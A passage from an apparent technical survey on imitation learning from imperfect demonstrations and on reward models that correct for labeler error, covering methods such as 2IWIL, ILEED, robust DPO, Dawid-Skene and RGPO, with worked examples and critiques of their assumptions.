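Scoring every action would take too long, so Wu and colleagues proposed two algorithms that combine a few scored examples with many unscored ones. Both build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish the learner's behavior from the demonstrators'. The other network chooses the learner's actions and receives a reward when the discriminator misclassifies them as a demonstrator's.

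The first algorithm, 2IWIL (two-step importance weighting imitation learning), begins by training a classifier to predict the missing scores. Let a be the classifier's penalty on an example if it came from the good policy, and b the penalty if it didn't. The expected penalty is r · a + (1 − r) · b, which equals r · (a − b) + b. Only the first term contains a score, so unscored examples can help estimate the second. The algorithm then runs GAIL, weighting each example by r(x)/α. Early braking gets a weight of 1.4 and very late braking 0.18.

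If the classifier predicts the scores badly, 2IWIL learns from the wrong weights. The other algorithm, IC-GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning with imperfect demonstration and confidence), avoids this by not predicting scores. It uses the scored examples to estimate what the bad behavior looks like, blends that with the learner's behavior, and trains the learner until the blend matches the recordings. In the braking example, bad behavior accounts for 0.10, 0.15 and 0.18 of the recordings. The learner must supply the remaining 0.40, 0.15 and 0.02, the same proportions as in the table.

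To test the algorithms, Wu and colleagues trained a program to control each of five simulated robots and saved two half-trained versions. They took equal amounts of data from all three versions, so about a third of the data was good, and scored a random 20 percent of it. This gave them 120 scored and 480 unscored examples for a four-legged robot, but only 4 scored and 16 unscored for a one-legged hopper.

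Both algorithms did much better than GAIL, which used the same demonstrations without scores. IC-GAIL came close to the fully trained program in four of the five tasks, while 2IWIL learned faster. The unscored examples also mattered. A version of GAIL that used only the scored examples, with their weights, reached about 0.2 for a two-legged walker, on a scale where random behavior gets 0 and the fully trained program gets 1.

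The scores in these experiments came from a classifier trained on the demonstrations, not from people. Wu and colleagues added random noise to the scores for the four-legged robot, and both algorithms still performed well. This is weak evidence that they would perform well with human scorers, because people's errors may not be random.

### Doing without scores

People also use scores differently. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) points out that a cautious person may give a demonstration a lower score than an optimistic person would. If each scores a different half of the demonstrations, the weights will partly reflect who scored each demonstration.

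Their method, CAIL, learns the weights from a ranking of a few demonstrations. The learner first computes how a step of imitation with the current weights would change it. It then measures how well its reward estimates would reproduce the ranking after that step, and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Finally, it takes the real step with the new weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that the ranking errors never increase from one step to the next if the steps are small and changes that improve the imitation also tend to improve the ranking.

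Zhang and colleagues ranked only 5 percent of the demonstrations, which was 10 of 200 in a reaching task. CAIL had the highest average return in all four of their main tests. Its lead over the next-best method was statistically significant in the reaching task and on a real robot arm, but not for a four-legged robot (p = 0.14) or a simulated arm (p = 0.10). The comparison also put 2IWIL at a disadvantage, because it relies on confidence scores and nobody had provided any. They made up the scores by spacing them evenly down the ranking.

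*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) presents ILEED, a method that only needs to know who gave each demonstration and uses no scores or rankings. For example, if we have thousands of chess games and know who played each one, we can estimate how good each player is while learning how to play.

When there are n possible actions, ILEED models the chance that a demonstrator takes action a as

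P(a) = ρ · π\*(a) + (1 − ρ) / n,

where π\* is the good policy and ρ is the demonstrator's expertise in that situation, between 0 and 1. Suppose there are four possible moves and the good policy always plays the first. A player with an expertise of 0.6 then plays it 70 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. The program looks for the policy and the levels of expertise that make the recorded actions most likely.

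ILEED lets expertise vary between situations by estimating which skills each situation calls for and how much of each skill a person has. If one demonstrator is good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming, the learner can copy what each does well and end up better than both. Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7 percent on average and by up to 60 percent.

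The same record can fit more than one level of expertise, though. A player who chooses the four moves 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent of the time may be fairly good if the position has one right move, or perfect if the best policy is to mix the moves in those proportions. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the learner can sometimes rule out the wrong explanation, because the same skills matter in several situations and changing the estimate of someone's expertise in one would worsen the fit in another. The proof assumes that the learner already knows which skills each situation requires, and that all demonstrators follow one good policy apart from random errors. The second assumption fixes the form of the planner in advance, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued a learner must.

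Another approach is to collect the scores where they are easier to get, such as in a simulator. Cao, Wang and Sadigh (2022), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer*, trained a network to predict confidence for one robot and then to recognize the corresponding behavior of another. The method compares sequences of steps as well as single steps. When two robots make burgers, for example, the order of the steps helps match one robot's bottom bun with the other's.

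One test transferred scores from a simulated arm with seven working joints to one with five. The second arm succeeded in 93 percent of trials, compared with 43 percent for GAIL without scores and 100 percent with the true scores. In a harder test, which included collisions and gave the network less helpful data for matching the arms, the figures were 52, 21 and 60 percent. The method requires every action of one robot to have a counterpart for the other. It also carries over the original scorer's idea of good behavior, even if that doesn't suit the new setting.

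### When poor demonstrations form the largest group

A learner can also place more confidence in demonstrated actions that its own policy is already likely to take. Wang, Du and Xu (2023) tested BCND, an existing method of this kind, in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*. When half of the demonstrations for a four-legged robot were good, BCND clearly beat plain imitation. Its lead shrank as the share of good demonstrations fell, and below 25 percent it did worse than plain imitation.

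A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose drivers brake early in 40 percent of the recordings and late in 60 percent, and braking late is a mistake. A plain imitator learns to brake early 40 percent of the time. If the learner uses its own probabilities as weights, early braking gets 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and late braking gets 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The new policy brakes early 31 percent of the time, and 23 percent after another round. If 60 percent of the recordings had shown early braking, the same procedure would have raised its share to 69 percent and then 77 percent.

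Good behavior only has to be more common than any single mistake. If 40 percent of drivers braked correctly and the rest were split evenly among three different mistakes, one round of weighting would raise correct braking to 57 percent. So this kind of weighting removes scattered errors, but it reinforces an error that most demonstrators share.

Wang and colleagues' own method, UID, aims to identify poor demonstrations without estimating a confidence score for each one. Early in training, the learner performs badly, so the discriminator treats demonstrations that resemble the learner's behavior as poor, and the learner imitates the rest. UID did better than BCND when good demonstrations were scarce. But the paper's theorem shows that a learner trained to the optimum would match the whole set of demonstrations, including the bad ones.

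### Choosing training data for robots

Robotics researchers now often apply the same idea before training by scoring whole demonstrations and discarding the worst, which they call curation. Much of the data comes from people who steer a robot arm by remote control and whose skill varies widely.

Some of this work uses influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example were given slightly more weight. *CUPID* (2025) trains a policy on all the data, has the robot attempt the task with it, and uses influence functions to trace the robot's successes and failures back to the demonstrations that contributed to them.

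*Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from a small set of demonstrations that show the desired behavior. For each step in the training data and in the small set, its method, QoQ, calculates how the policy's parameters would have to change to fit that step better. If the changes for two steps are similar, training on one should help with the other. QoQ scores each training step by how similar its change is to the closest match in the small set, and scores each demonstration by the average over its steps.

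In one simulation, a robot had to put a can into a bin, and half of the 200 recorded attempts had failed. Using ten successful attempts as a guide, QoQ selected data that came almost entirely (99 percent) from successes. A policy trained on that data succeeded 99 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the best alternative. When a real robot had to grasp a banana, the success rates were 87 and 57 percent. However, Lee and colleagues used the known number of successful attempts to set how many QoQ kept.

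A faster approach uses only the arm's motion. In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) break the path of the robot's hand into frequencies and add up their power, on the theory that clumsy demonstrators make more abrupt corrections. Ranking a dataset this way took 10 seconds, compared with about six hours for *CUPID*.

They removed half of the data in each of eight simulated tests and trained policies on the rest. These policies had an average success rate of 74 percent, compared with 58 percent without filtering and 72 percent when they filtered by the data's own quality labels. Filtering with *CUPID* gave 53 percent, worse than not filtering. They also asked five older adults to teach a robot to open a microwave. Removing 40 percent of each person's demonstrations raised the average success rate from 15 to 38 percent,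 although each rate is based on only 20 attempts per person.

These results are encouraging, but it isn't clear that the metric measures smoothness. By Parseval's theorem, the total power over all frequencies depends only on the size and number of the recorded values, so shuffling the hand positions into a random order would leave it unchanged. Under the published formula, moving the hand along the same path at half the speed would roughly quadruple the score, and a higher score means lower quality. Unless the program leaves out some frequencies, it may mostly be removing slow demonstrations. Both struggling novices and people who like to be careful are often slow.

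### Which defects can a metric find?

Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, tested seven ways of scoring demonstrations. The demonstrations came from a scripted program that picked up an object in a simulator and carried it to a goal. Bedi spoiled 40 percent of them. In one version, Bedi mostly made small changes, such as adding tremor or cutting the recording short. In the other, the gripper opened too early and dropped the object on the way.

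The audit gave each metric a detection score, the chance that it rated a clean demonstration above a spoiled one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It also trained policies on 150 of the demonstrations that each metric favored. An outlier detector that used only the robot's actions found the small changes very well, scoring 0.97, and removing what it flagged raised success from 55 to 71 percent. The same detector was almost useless for finding dropped objects.

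| How the 150 demonstrations were chosen | Detection of dropped objects | Success of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean demonstrations only | – | 63% |
| Similarity to the nearest other demonstrations | 0.86 | 48% |
| Agreement with the average path | 0.76 | 37% |
| At random from all the data | – | 36% |
| Outlier detector (actions only) | 0.54 | 35% |
| Variety of actions | 0.47 | 31% |
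| Smoothness | 0.24 | 27% |

Choosing the smoothest demonstrations gave a lower success rate than choosing at random, because the smoothness metric tended to give higher scores to those in which the robot dropped the object. With only three training runs per metric, this gap could be due to chance. The clearer result is that none of the metrics based only on actions helped. Even agreement with the average path, which detected the defects fairly well, hardly improved the policy.

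Bedi points out that averaging over demonstrations removes most of a tremor, which is noise, but not an early release, which is a systematic error. The audit used one simple task, and Bedi chose the early release partly because it would be hard to see in the actions alone, so the exact figures may not apply to real robots.

### Style and skill

Most of these methods assume there is one good way to do the task. To see what happens in ILEED's model when there are two, suppose four people each steer a robot arm past a bottle. Three always go left, one always goes right, and both routes are equally good.

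If the good policy always goes left, the model can give the first three people an expertise of 1 and the fourth an expertise of 0. Each choice of left then has probability 1 and the choice of right has probability 1/2, so all four choices together have probability 1/2. If the good policy uses each route half the time, every choice has probability 1/2 and all four together have probability 1/16. The model therefore fits best when it treats the fourth person as acting at random, even though they always go right. If two people went each way, the model would fit equally well with either pair as the experts.

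This calculation applies to ILEED's model for a fixed list of actions. The result can be less severe in ILEED's model for continuous movements, because the good policy there can contain several separate clusters of actions.

Curation metrics can make the same mistake. Comparing each demonstration with the average path penalizes any uncommon route. Comparing it with its nearest neighbors, which worked best at detecting dropped objects, would not penalize a route that several people use, but would penalize one that only one person uses. Bedi's audit could not measure this because all the clean demonstrations came from the same scripted program.

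Preliminary experiments by Lee and colleagues provide some direct evidence of the problem. When they selected individual steps instead of whole demonstrations, the method chose too many moments of grasping and filtered out some of the varied strategies that had also succeeded. Selecting whole demonstrations gave a higher success rate, which they attribute to better coverage of different situations.

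QoQ scores each training demonstration by its closest match, which may also protect uncommon strategies. Suppose nine of the ten guiding demonstrations go left around the bottle and one goes right. A training demonstration that goes right might have a similarity of 0.9 to that one and 0 to the others. Its closest match gives it a score of 0.9, whereas averaging over all ten would give it 0.09. But if all ten guiding demonstrations went left, it would score badly either way.

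Comparing results is a better way to separate style from skill. If people who go right succeed as often as people who go left, going right isn't evidence of poor skill. In Kim and colleagues' maze, where each demonstrator knew a different portal, a learner that allowed for the possibility that demonstrators were equally good could combine what they all knew. Agia's dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which includes the work on *CUPID*, uses a robot's failures to identify which demonstrated strategies are robust. This tests what works for the robot, so a strategy could fail even if the person who demonstrated it made no mistake.

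Results can separate style from skill only if people agree on what counts as a good result. In one of Cao, Wang and Sadigh's tests, a robot arm had to put a cube on a shelf. The researchers set the reward at 300 for the middle, 200 for the left and 100 for the right. Someone who wanted the cube on the right and put it there would have received a lower reward than someone who aimed for the right but hit the middle by accident.

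## How do reward models allow for labeler error?

A label records only that someone picked answer A over answer B, so a mistaken label looks exactly like a correct one, whereas a recording of a robot dropping a cube shows the failure. To allow for labeling mistakes, researchers have to add assumptions about how labelers make them.

The Bradley–Terry model allows for some labeler error, but it assumes that errors become rare as the gap in reward grows. If A's reward is 10 higher than B's, the model predicts that a labeler will pick B only about once in 22,000 comparisons. Accidental slips happen far more often than that, because they are about as common on easy comparisons as on hard ones. When a labeler picks B by accident, the reward model has a loss of 10 on that label, and training shrinks the gap to reduce the loss. If the model allowed for one label in ten being wrong, the loss would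 be only 2.3, and the slip would have much less influence.

### Correcting for flipped labels

A random-flip model assumes that every label has the same chance, ε, of being the reverse of what the labeler meant. If a share p of labelers really prefer A, the share who appear to choose it is

s = (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p).

The first term covers people who prefer A and record it correctly. The second covers people who prefer B but record A by accident. Solving for p gives the correction:

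p = (s − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose 80 percent of labelers choose A. If we assume that 10 percent of labels are flipped, the corrected share is (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 87.5 percent. If we assume 20 percent, it is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 100 percent.

| Assumed flips | Corrected share for A | Corrected share for B | Gap in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 1.95 |
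| 20% | 100% | 0% | No upper limit |

The labels rule out a flip rate of 30 percent, because it would put the corrected share at 125 percent. Any rate from 0 to 20 percent fits them, so someone has to choose the rate.

Now suppose that no labeler made a mistake, and the other 20 percent really prefer B. The recorded shares are the same as before, so the formula gives the same results. If we assume that 20 percent of labels are flipped, it reduces B's share to zero. If we assume 10 percent, it reduces B's share to 12.5 percent. Whenever real opinion is unevenly split, the correction makes the majority look larger than it was.

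### Robust versions of DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the flip model to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO calculates the gap in reward from the language model's own probabilities:

h = τ · [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))].

Here π(A) is the chance that the model in training gives answer A, π₀(A) is the same chance for the starting model, and τ controls how close the model in training stays to the starting model. Suppose τ is 1, and training has doubled the chance of A and halved the chance of B. Then h is log 4, or 1.39, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 80 percent of labelers will choose A. If 80 percent did choose A, ordinary DPO would leave the probabilities unchanged. With an assumed flip rate of 20 percent, the corrected share choosing A is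 100 percent, so training would keep pushing the chance of B towards zero.

In practice, most pairs have only one label, so there is no share to correct. Chowdhury and colleagues change the loss instead. Let L(A) be the ordinary DPO loss for a label that favors A, and L(B) the loss if the label had favored B. The robust loss for a label favoring A is

[(1 − ε) · L(A) − ε · L(B)] / (1 − 2ε).

With ε at 0.1, this is 1.125 · L(A) − 0.125 · L(B). Averaged over the random flips, it equals the ordinary loss on the label the person meant to give. A flipped label pushes the model in the wrong direction harder than under ordinary DPO, but correct labels also push harder, and there are more of them. Training also needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as much data, which is 1.6 times at a flip rate of 10 percent and 25 times at 40 percent.

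An earlier method, conservative DPO, adds the second term instead of subtracting it. In the example with 80 percent choosing A and a flip rate of 10 percent, the target share for A is 74 percent under conservative DPO and 87.5 percent under robust DPO. The two methods assume the same amount of error but adjust the share in opposite directions. Conservative DPO is less accurate if the flips are real, but it does less harm to people who really prefer B.

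In the main test of robust DPO, a language model had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. Chowdhury and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to label the better of two continuations, then reversed 40 percent of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, robust DPO scored 0.99 on average, the same as ordinary DPO trained on the original labels. When trained on the partly reversed labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83.

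They also used real labels from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people compared answers from Anthropic's models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Nobody knew its true flip rate, so they tried four values between 10 and 40 percent and kept 10 percent, which gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. Robust DPO then improved a Llama 2 model's win rate by 51 percent, compared with 46 percent for ordinary DPO. The 10 percent setting was therefore useful, but these results don't show that 10 percent of the labels were mistakes.

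Randomly flipping preference labels is still a standard way to test these methods. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reverses a fixed share of pairs to represent labels that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". But a subjective label differs from a random flip, because the same person would probably give it again.

### A reliability for each labeler

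A single flip rate applies equally to careful and careless labelers. Reliability models keep the Boltzmann formula but give each labeler j a separate βⱼ, so the chance of picking A over B depends on βⱼ · (r(A) − r(B)).

If A is worth 1 more than B, a labeler with a β of 2 picks A 88 percent of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 picks it 62 percent of the time. The learner can then give more weight to the first labeler's answers.

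As we saw earlier, choices alone can't separate β from the size of the rewards. But *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) shows that they can reveal the ratio between labelers' β values. If two labelers judge the same pair of options many times, and their log-odds of choosing the better one are about 2 and 0.5, then the first labeler's β is about four times the second's, whatever the true difference in reward between the options.

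A researcher can estimate the actual values of β using tasks where the reward is known. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* gave people reward functions to follow and estimated β from how well their feedback matched those functions. Four reward functions with five questions each were enough for a useful estimate. This assumes people are as reliable in the real task as in the practice one.

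*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) proves that a learner with unlimited random comparisons will find the true reward even if its labelers have different values of β. The proof assumes that the labelers share a reward function and differ only in how noisily they follow it. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that one number per labeler can be too crude, since someone may be reliable on some types of prompt but not others.

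### Estimating errors without an answer key

Long before RLHF, *Maximum likelihood estimation of observer error-rates using the EM algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate labelers' error rates without knowing the correct answers. Dawid and Skene had medical records in mind, where several clinicians may record different things about the same patient.

Their model gives each labeler a table of probabilities. The entry Cⱼ(t, k) is the chance that labeler j gives label k when the correct label is t. The method usually starts from the majority vote and then alternates between two steps. It first estimates the correct label for each item, using

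P(t given the labels) ∝ π(t) × the product of Cⱼ(t, kⱼ) over all labelers,

where π(t) is how common label t is overall and kⱼ is the label that labeler j gave. It then compares each labeler's answers with these estimates and updates their table. The two steps repeat until the numbers settle.

Suppose the current estimates are that Ana is right 90 percent of the time and Bo and Cal are each right 60 percent of the time. On one pair, Ana picks A while Bo and Cal pick B. If A is correct, the chance of these three labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. Assuming A and B were equally likely to be correct before the labels were considered, A is correct with probability 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80 percent, even though B won the vote. In the next step, the pair counts as 0.8 of a correct answer for Ana and 0.2 of a correct answer for each of Bo and Cal.

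The method assumes that each item has one correct label and that labelers make mistakes independently. It also has to assume that labelers are right more often than wrong. If we reversed every correct answer and changed Ana's accuracy from 90 to 10 percent and the others' from 60 to 40, the recorded labels would be just as probable. Armstrong and Mindermann's negated planner creates the same ambiguity. Starting from the majority vote normally leads to the version in which labelers are mostly right.

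MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a simpler model aimed at spam labelers. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*. Each labeler has a probability of spamming, m. When they aren't spamming, they give the correct label, and when they are, they choose by habit:

P(label k) = (1 − m) · [1 if k is correct, otherwise 0] + m · h(k),

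where h(k) is how often the labeler picks k when spamming. Someone who spams 30 percent of the time, and then clicks the left answer in nine cases out of ten, is right 97 percent of the time when the left answer is correct and 73 percent when the right one is. The model can use this difference to detect the habit. Researchers have also used its scores to decide which labelers to remove from a dataset.

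### Applying it to language models

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's method to preference data. In its version, RGPO (Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization), the correct label for a pair can be A, B or a tie, and a label counts as noise if it differs from the estimated correct one. RGPO discards pairs it estimates to be ties and gives the others more weight when reliable labelers agree. With five equally reliable labelers, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 under the basic scaling, and a pair split three to two gets 0.51.

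The tests used real disagreement between labelers, with no artificial flips. One dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons by 227 labelers. Adding RGPO to DPO on this data raised a Llama 3 model's win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 43.7 to 46.6 percent, but lowered a Qwen2.5 model's from 78.2 to 77.1 percent. RGPO helped more with SimPO, a relative of DPO that was unstable on the second dataset, HelpSteer2. Adding RGPO to SimPO on HelpSteer2 raised the Llama model's Arena-Hard win rate from 6.1 to 26.1 percent, still below the 36.9 percent it scored before any of this training.

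Some of the improvement may come from dropping close comparisons. RGPO classified 29 percent of the MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12 percent under simple averaging. When Huang and colleagues removed the pairs that labelers said they were least sure about, the Llama model's win rate with DPO rose to 45.2 percent, a gain about half as large as RGPO's.

The reliability scores are also hard to interpret. On MultiPref, the lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had labeled very few pairs, so the method had little evidence about them. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its labelers, so Huang and colleagues treated the first label listed for every pair as one person's, the second as another's, and so on. They found consistent differences between these positions, but a position's score may not describe any actual person.

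The win rates don't show whether RGPO removed errors or preferences. They measure how the trained model's answers compare with GPT-4's under one standard, not whether the labelers who lost influence were satisfied with the result.

### Checking for carelessness

Another way to judge labelers is to have an expert check some of their work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show why this is inefficient when careful people disagree. In their model, a labeler considers an item carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin:

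P(picks A) = η · p + (1 − η) / 2.

Here p is the share of the whole population that prefers A. Unlike MACE, this model doesn't assume that a careful labeler gives the one correct answer.

Suppose 60 percent of people prefer A, and the expert is also 60 percent likely to choose it. A fully careful labeler then agrees with the expert 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of the time. A labeler who flips a coin agrees 50 percent of the time, so the expert would need a very large number of checks to tell the two apart.

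Liu and colleagues propose giving labelers some items twice, and they model noise as a labeler contradicting their own earlier answer. If careful labelers repeat their answer 95 percent of the time and those who answer at random do so 50 percent of the time, this method needs far fewer checks. For the comparison, they used estimates of p from four real datasets but assumed how often careful labelers change their answers instead of measuring it. For three of the datasets, they calculated that even an ideal expert check would need about 100 to 500 items per labeler.

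Showing labelers the same comparison more than once detects random labels but misses careless habits. A labeler who always picks the longer answer will give the same label each time, and so will one who overlooks the same factual error each time.

Companies also collect preferences from ordinary users, who sometimes see two answers to a question and click the one they like. The company can't ask users to repeat questions they chose themselves. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users pick the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

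1/2 + η · (μ − 1/2).

If μ is 74 percent and a user picks the stronger model 62 percent of the time, their estimated attentiveness is 0.12 / 0.24, or 0.5. With 50 clicks, the observed share is typically off by about 7 percentage points, which changes the estimate by about 0.3.

The clicks alone can't determine both μ and how attentive a user is. A user who picks the stronger model 60 percent of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 60 percent, or mostly guessing with μ at 100 percent. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is known and is the same for every user. They say a company could estimate it by having experts label a few dozen comparisons.

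The tests used 400 simulated users, each giving 50 labels. An existing reward model made a user's choices when the user was attentive, and the choices were random when the user was inattentive. In the main tests, keeping only the 80 percent of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate over the starting model by 1 to 6 percentage points. When both answers in a comparison came from the same model, filtering did not change the win rate, because attentive and inattentive users looked alike.

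All the noise in this test was artificial, and the attentive users all had the same taste. A real user might read both answers closely and sometimes prefer the weaker model's because it is written more plainly. If they picked each model half the time, the formula would give them an attentiveness of zero.

### Labels that contradict similar ones

If each item has only one label, a method can compare it with labels on similar items. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, do this with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches recorded labels with the reward model's predictions. The cost of matching item i's label with the prediction for item j is

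squared distance between i and j + loss between i's label and j's prediction.

The distance measures how different the two texts are in meaning. A match therefore has a small discrepancy if the texts are similar and the label fits the prediction. SelectiveRM finds the matches that cover a chosen share of the data with the smallest total discrepancy, and trains only on those. It treats the remaining labels as noise.

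To choose that share, Pan and colleagues first estimate how much noise a dataset contains. They use Cleanlab, a separate program that flags labels that a trained classifier finds improbable. These were its estimates for five common datasets:

| Dataset | Labeled by | Items | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
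| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Chowdhury and colleagues settled on a flip rate of 10 percent for the HH-RLHF dataset. The estimates differ so much partly because the lower one is the setting that worked best in training, while the higher one is the share of labels that a classifier rated unlikely.

The high figures may also reflect how Pan and colleagues set up the problem. Their reward model scores each answer on its own, but HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers someone preferred. A mediocre answer can win against a bad one and lose against a good one, so the same answer could correctly receive either label. If people also want different things, a classifier will assign low probability to many labels that accurately reflect someone's preference.

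Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM only on the three datasets with low estimated noise, which they treated as correct. They divided the scores into high and low, then flipped 20 percent of the training labels in the main test. On HelpSteer, the average squared error was 0.083 with ordinary training, 0.066 with the best competing method and 0.063 with SelectiveRM. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the errors were 0.089, 0.062 and 0.057. These are good results for artificial flips, but the test didn't include the two datasets with the highest estimated noise.

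The SelectiveRM paper acknowledges that the method could fail if errors follow a consistent pattern. It could also fail on minority preferences, since these can follow a consistent pattern too. If 80 percent of labels on blunt answers are low and 20 percent are high, and SelectiveRM keeps 80 percent of the data, it may minimize its objective by dropping every high label.

### One correct answer per item

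These methods work well when errors are scattered and most labelers can recognize the better answer. Accidental clicks and random guesses rarely favor the same answer across many items, so they are easy to detect by comparison with other labels. The methods also handle clear factual errors well. If one answer puts Paris in Italy, the few labelers who choose it are probably careless, and giving their labels less weight will improve the reward model.

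Most of the methods assume that each item has one correct answer. In Dawid and Skene's method and MACE, this is the label an accurate labeler would give. The flip and reliability models allow careful labelers to differ by chance, but they use one reward function for everyone, so unless the two answers are tied, one must be better for all labelers. Liu and colleagues' model is a partial exception, since it allows that careful people may choose differently.

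Huang and colleagues openly assume a "latent true preference", which they describe as a statistical way to combine conflicting labels that isn't meant to force one objectively correct answer. RGPO still trains the model towards one answer and away from the other. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies a similar assumption in ordinary RLHF, that combining conflicting labels recovers the true signal. Evidence that labelers often disagree for good reasons counts against this assumption. Some newer models give different groups their own reward functions.

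Suppose five people each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, one long and one short. Three always choose the long answer and two always choose the short one. Dawid and Skene's model can fit these labels perfectly by treating the long answer as always correct, the first three people as always right, and the other two as always wrong. It then counts each of the two people's votes for a short answer as evidence for the long one, rather than ignoring it.

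The two labelers may just prefer short answers, or they may have found errors in all the long answers because only they checked the facts. The model gives the same result in both cases.

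## How often do labelers disagree, and how much of it is error?

Two people who compare the same pair of AI outputs usually pick the same one about three times in four. To explain the disagreements, researchers have inferred labelers' reasons from the outputs, asked labelers to review their own answers, let people approve more than one output, and compared demographic groups. In the most direct measurement of error, which used a language puzzle, labelers later rejected about 15 percent of their own labels. None of these studies gives an equivalent figure for RLHF preference labels.

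### Agreement in early RLHF work

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers who picked the best of four outputs agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They agreed with hired labelers 38 percent of the time on one task and 46 percent on another. Agreement was higher when people chose between two outputs. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports 72 percent agreement among labelers and 73 percent among researchers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 73 percent among the labelers who produced the training data and 77 percent among a separate group who had not taken the screening test.

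An agreement rate of 73 percent could arise if opinion split 84 to 16 on every pair, or if everyone agreed on 46 percent of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. Mistakes, differences in taste or a mixture of the two could produce either pattern.

In the summarization work, researchers agreed with each other on about 65 percent of the hardest comparisons and 80 percent of the easiest, and about 95 percent of the time when they had discussed the comparisons. Discussion may have helped them notice errors, but it may also have led them to adopt the same standard, in which case the earlier disagreement wasn't a mistake.

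### Reasons for divided preferences

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four labelers compare each pair of answers and say whether the better one is slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five labelers score each answer from 1 to 5, and the difference between two answers' scores shows which one a labeler prefers. Zhang and colleagues found that in about 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, labelers disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. Labelers had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs.

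Carelessness alone could produce disagreement rates like these. Suppose four labelers all prefer the same answer, but each independently clicks the wrong one 10 percent of the time. All four would click the right one on only 66 percent of pairs, so their labels would conflict on about a third. With three labelers, the labels would conflict on 27 percent of pairs.

To find out why labelers disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read divided pairs and developed ten categories.

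| Source of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | What it means to "pretend" to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 or 53 words on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A list or headings for comparing two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
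| Complexity | How technical to be about Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to suggest ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | How to reject the premise of a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
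| Errors in the answers | A wrong answer about number theory | 14% | 24% |

A pair can belong to several categories, so each column adds up to about 160 percent. Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75 percent of the disagreements. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than labelers' mistakes.

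The categories do not fully support that conclusion. The errors in the last row are the AI's, and a labeler who chose the faulty answer may have missed the error or noticed it and cared more about something else. No category covers labelers who clicked the wrong button or stopped reading. If such a labeler happened to choose the longer answer, a researcher would probably attribute the disagreement to length.

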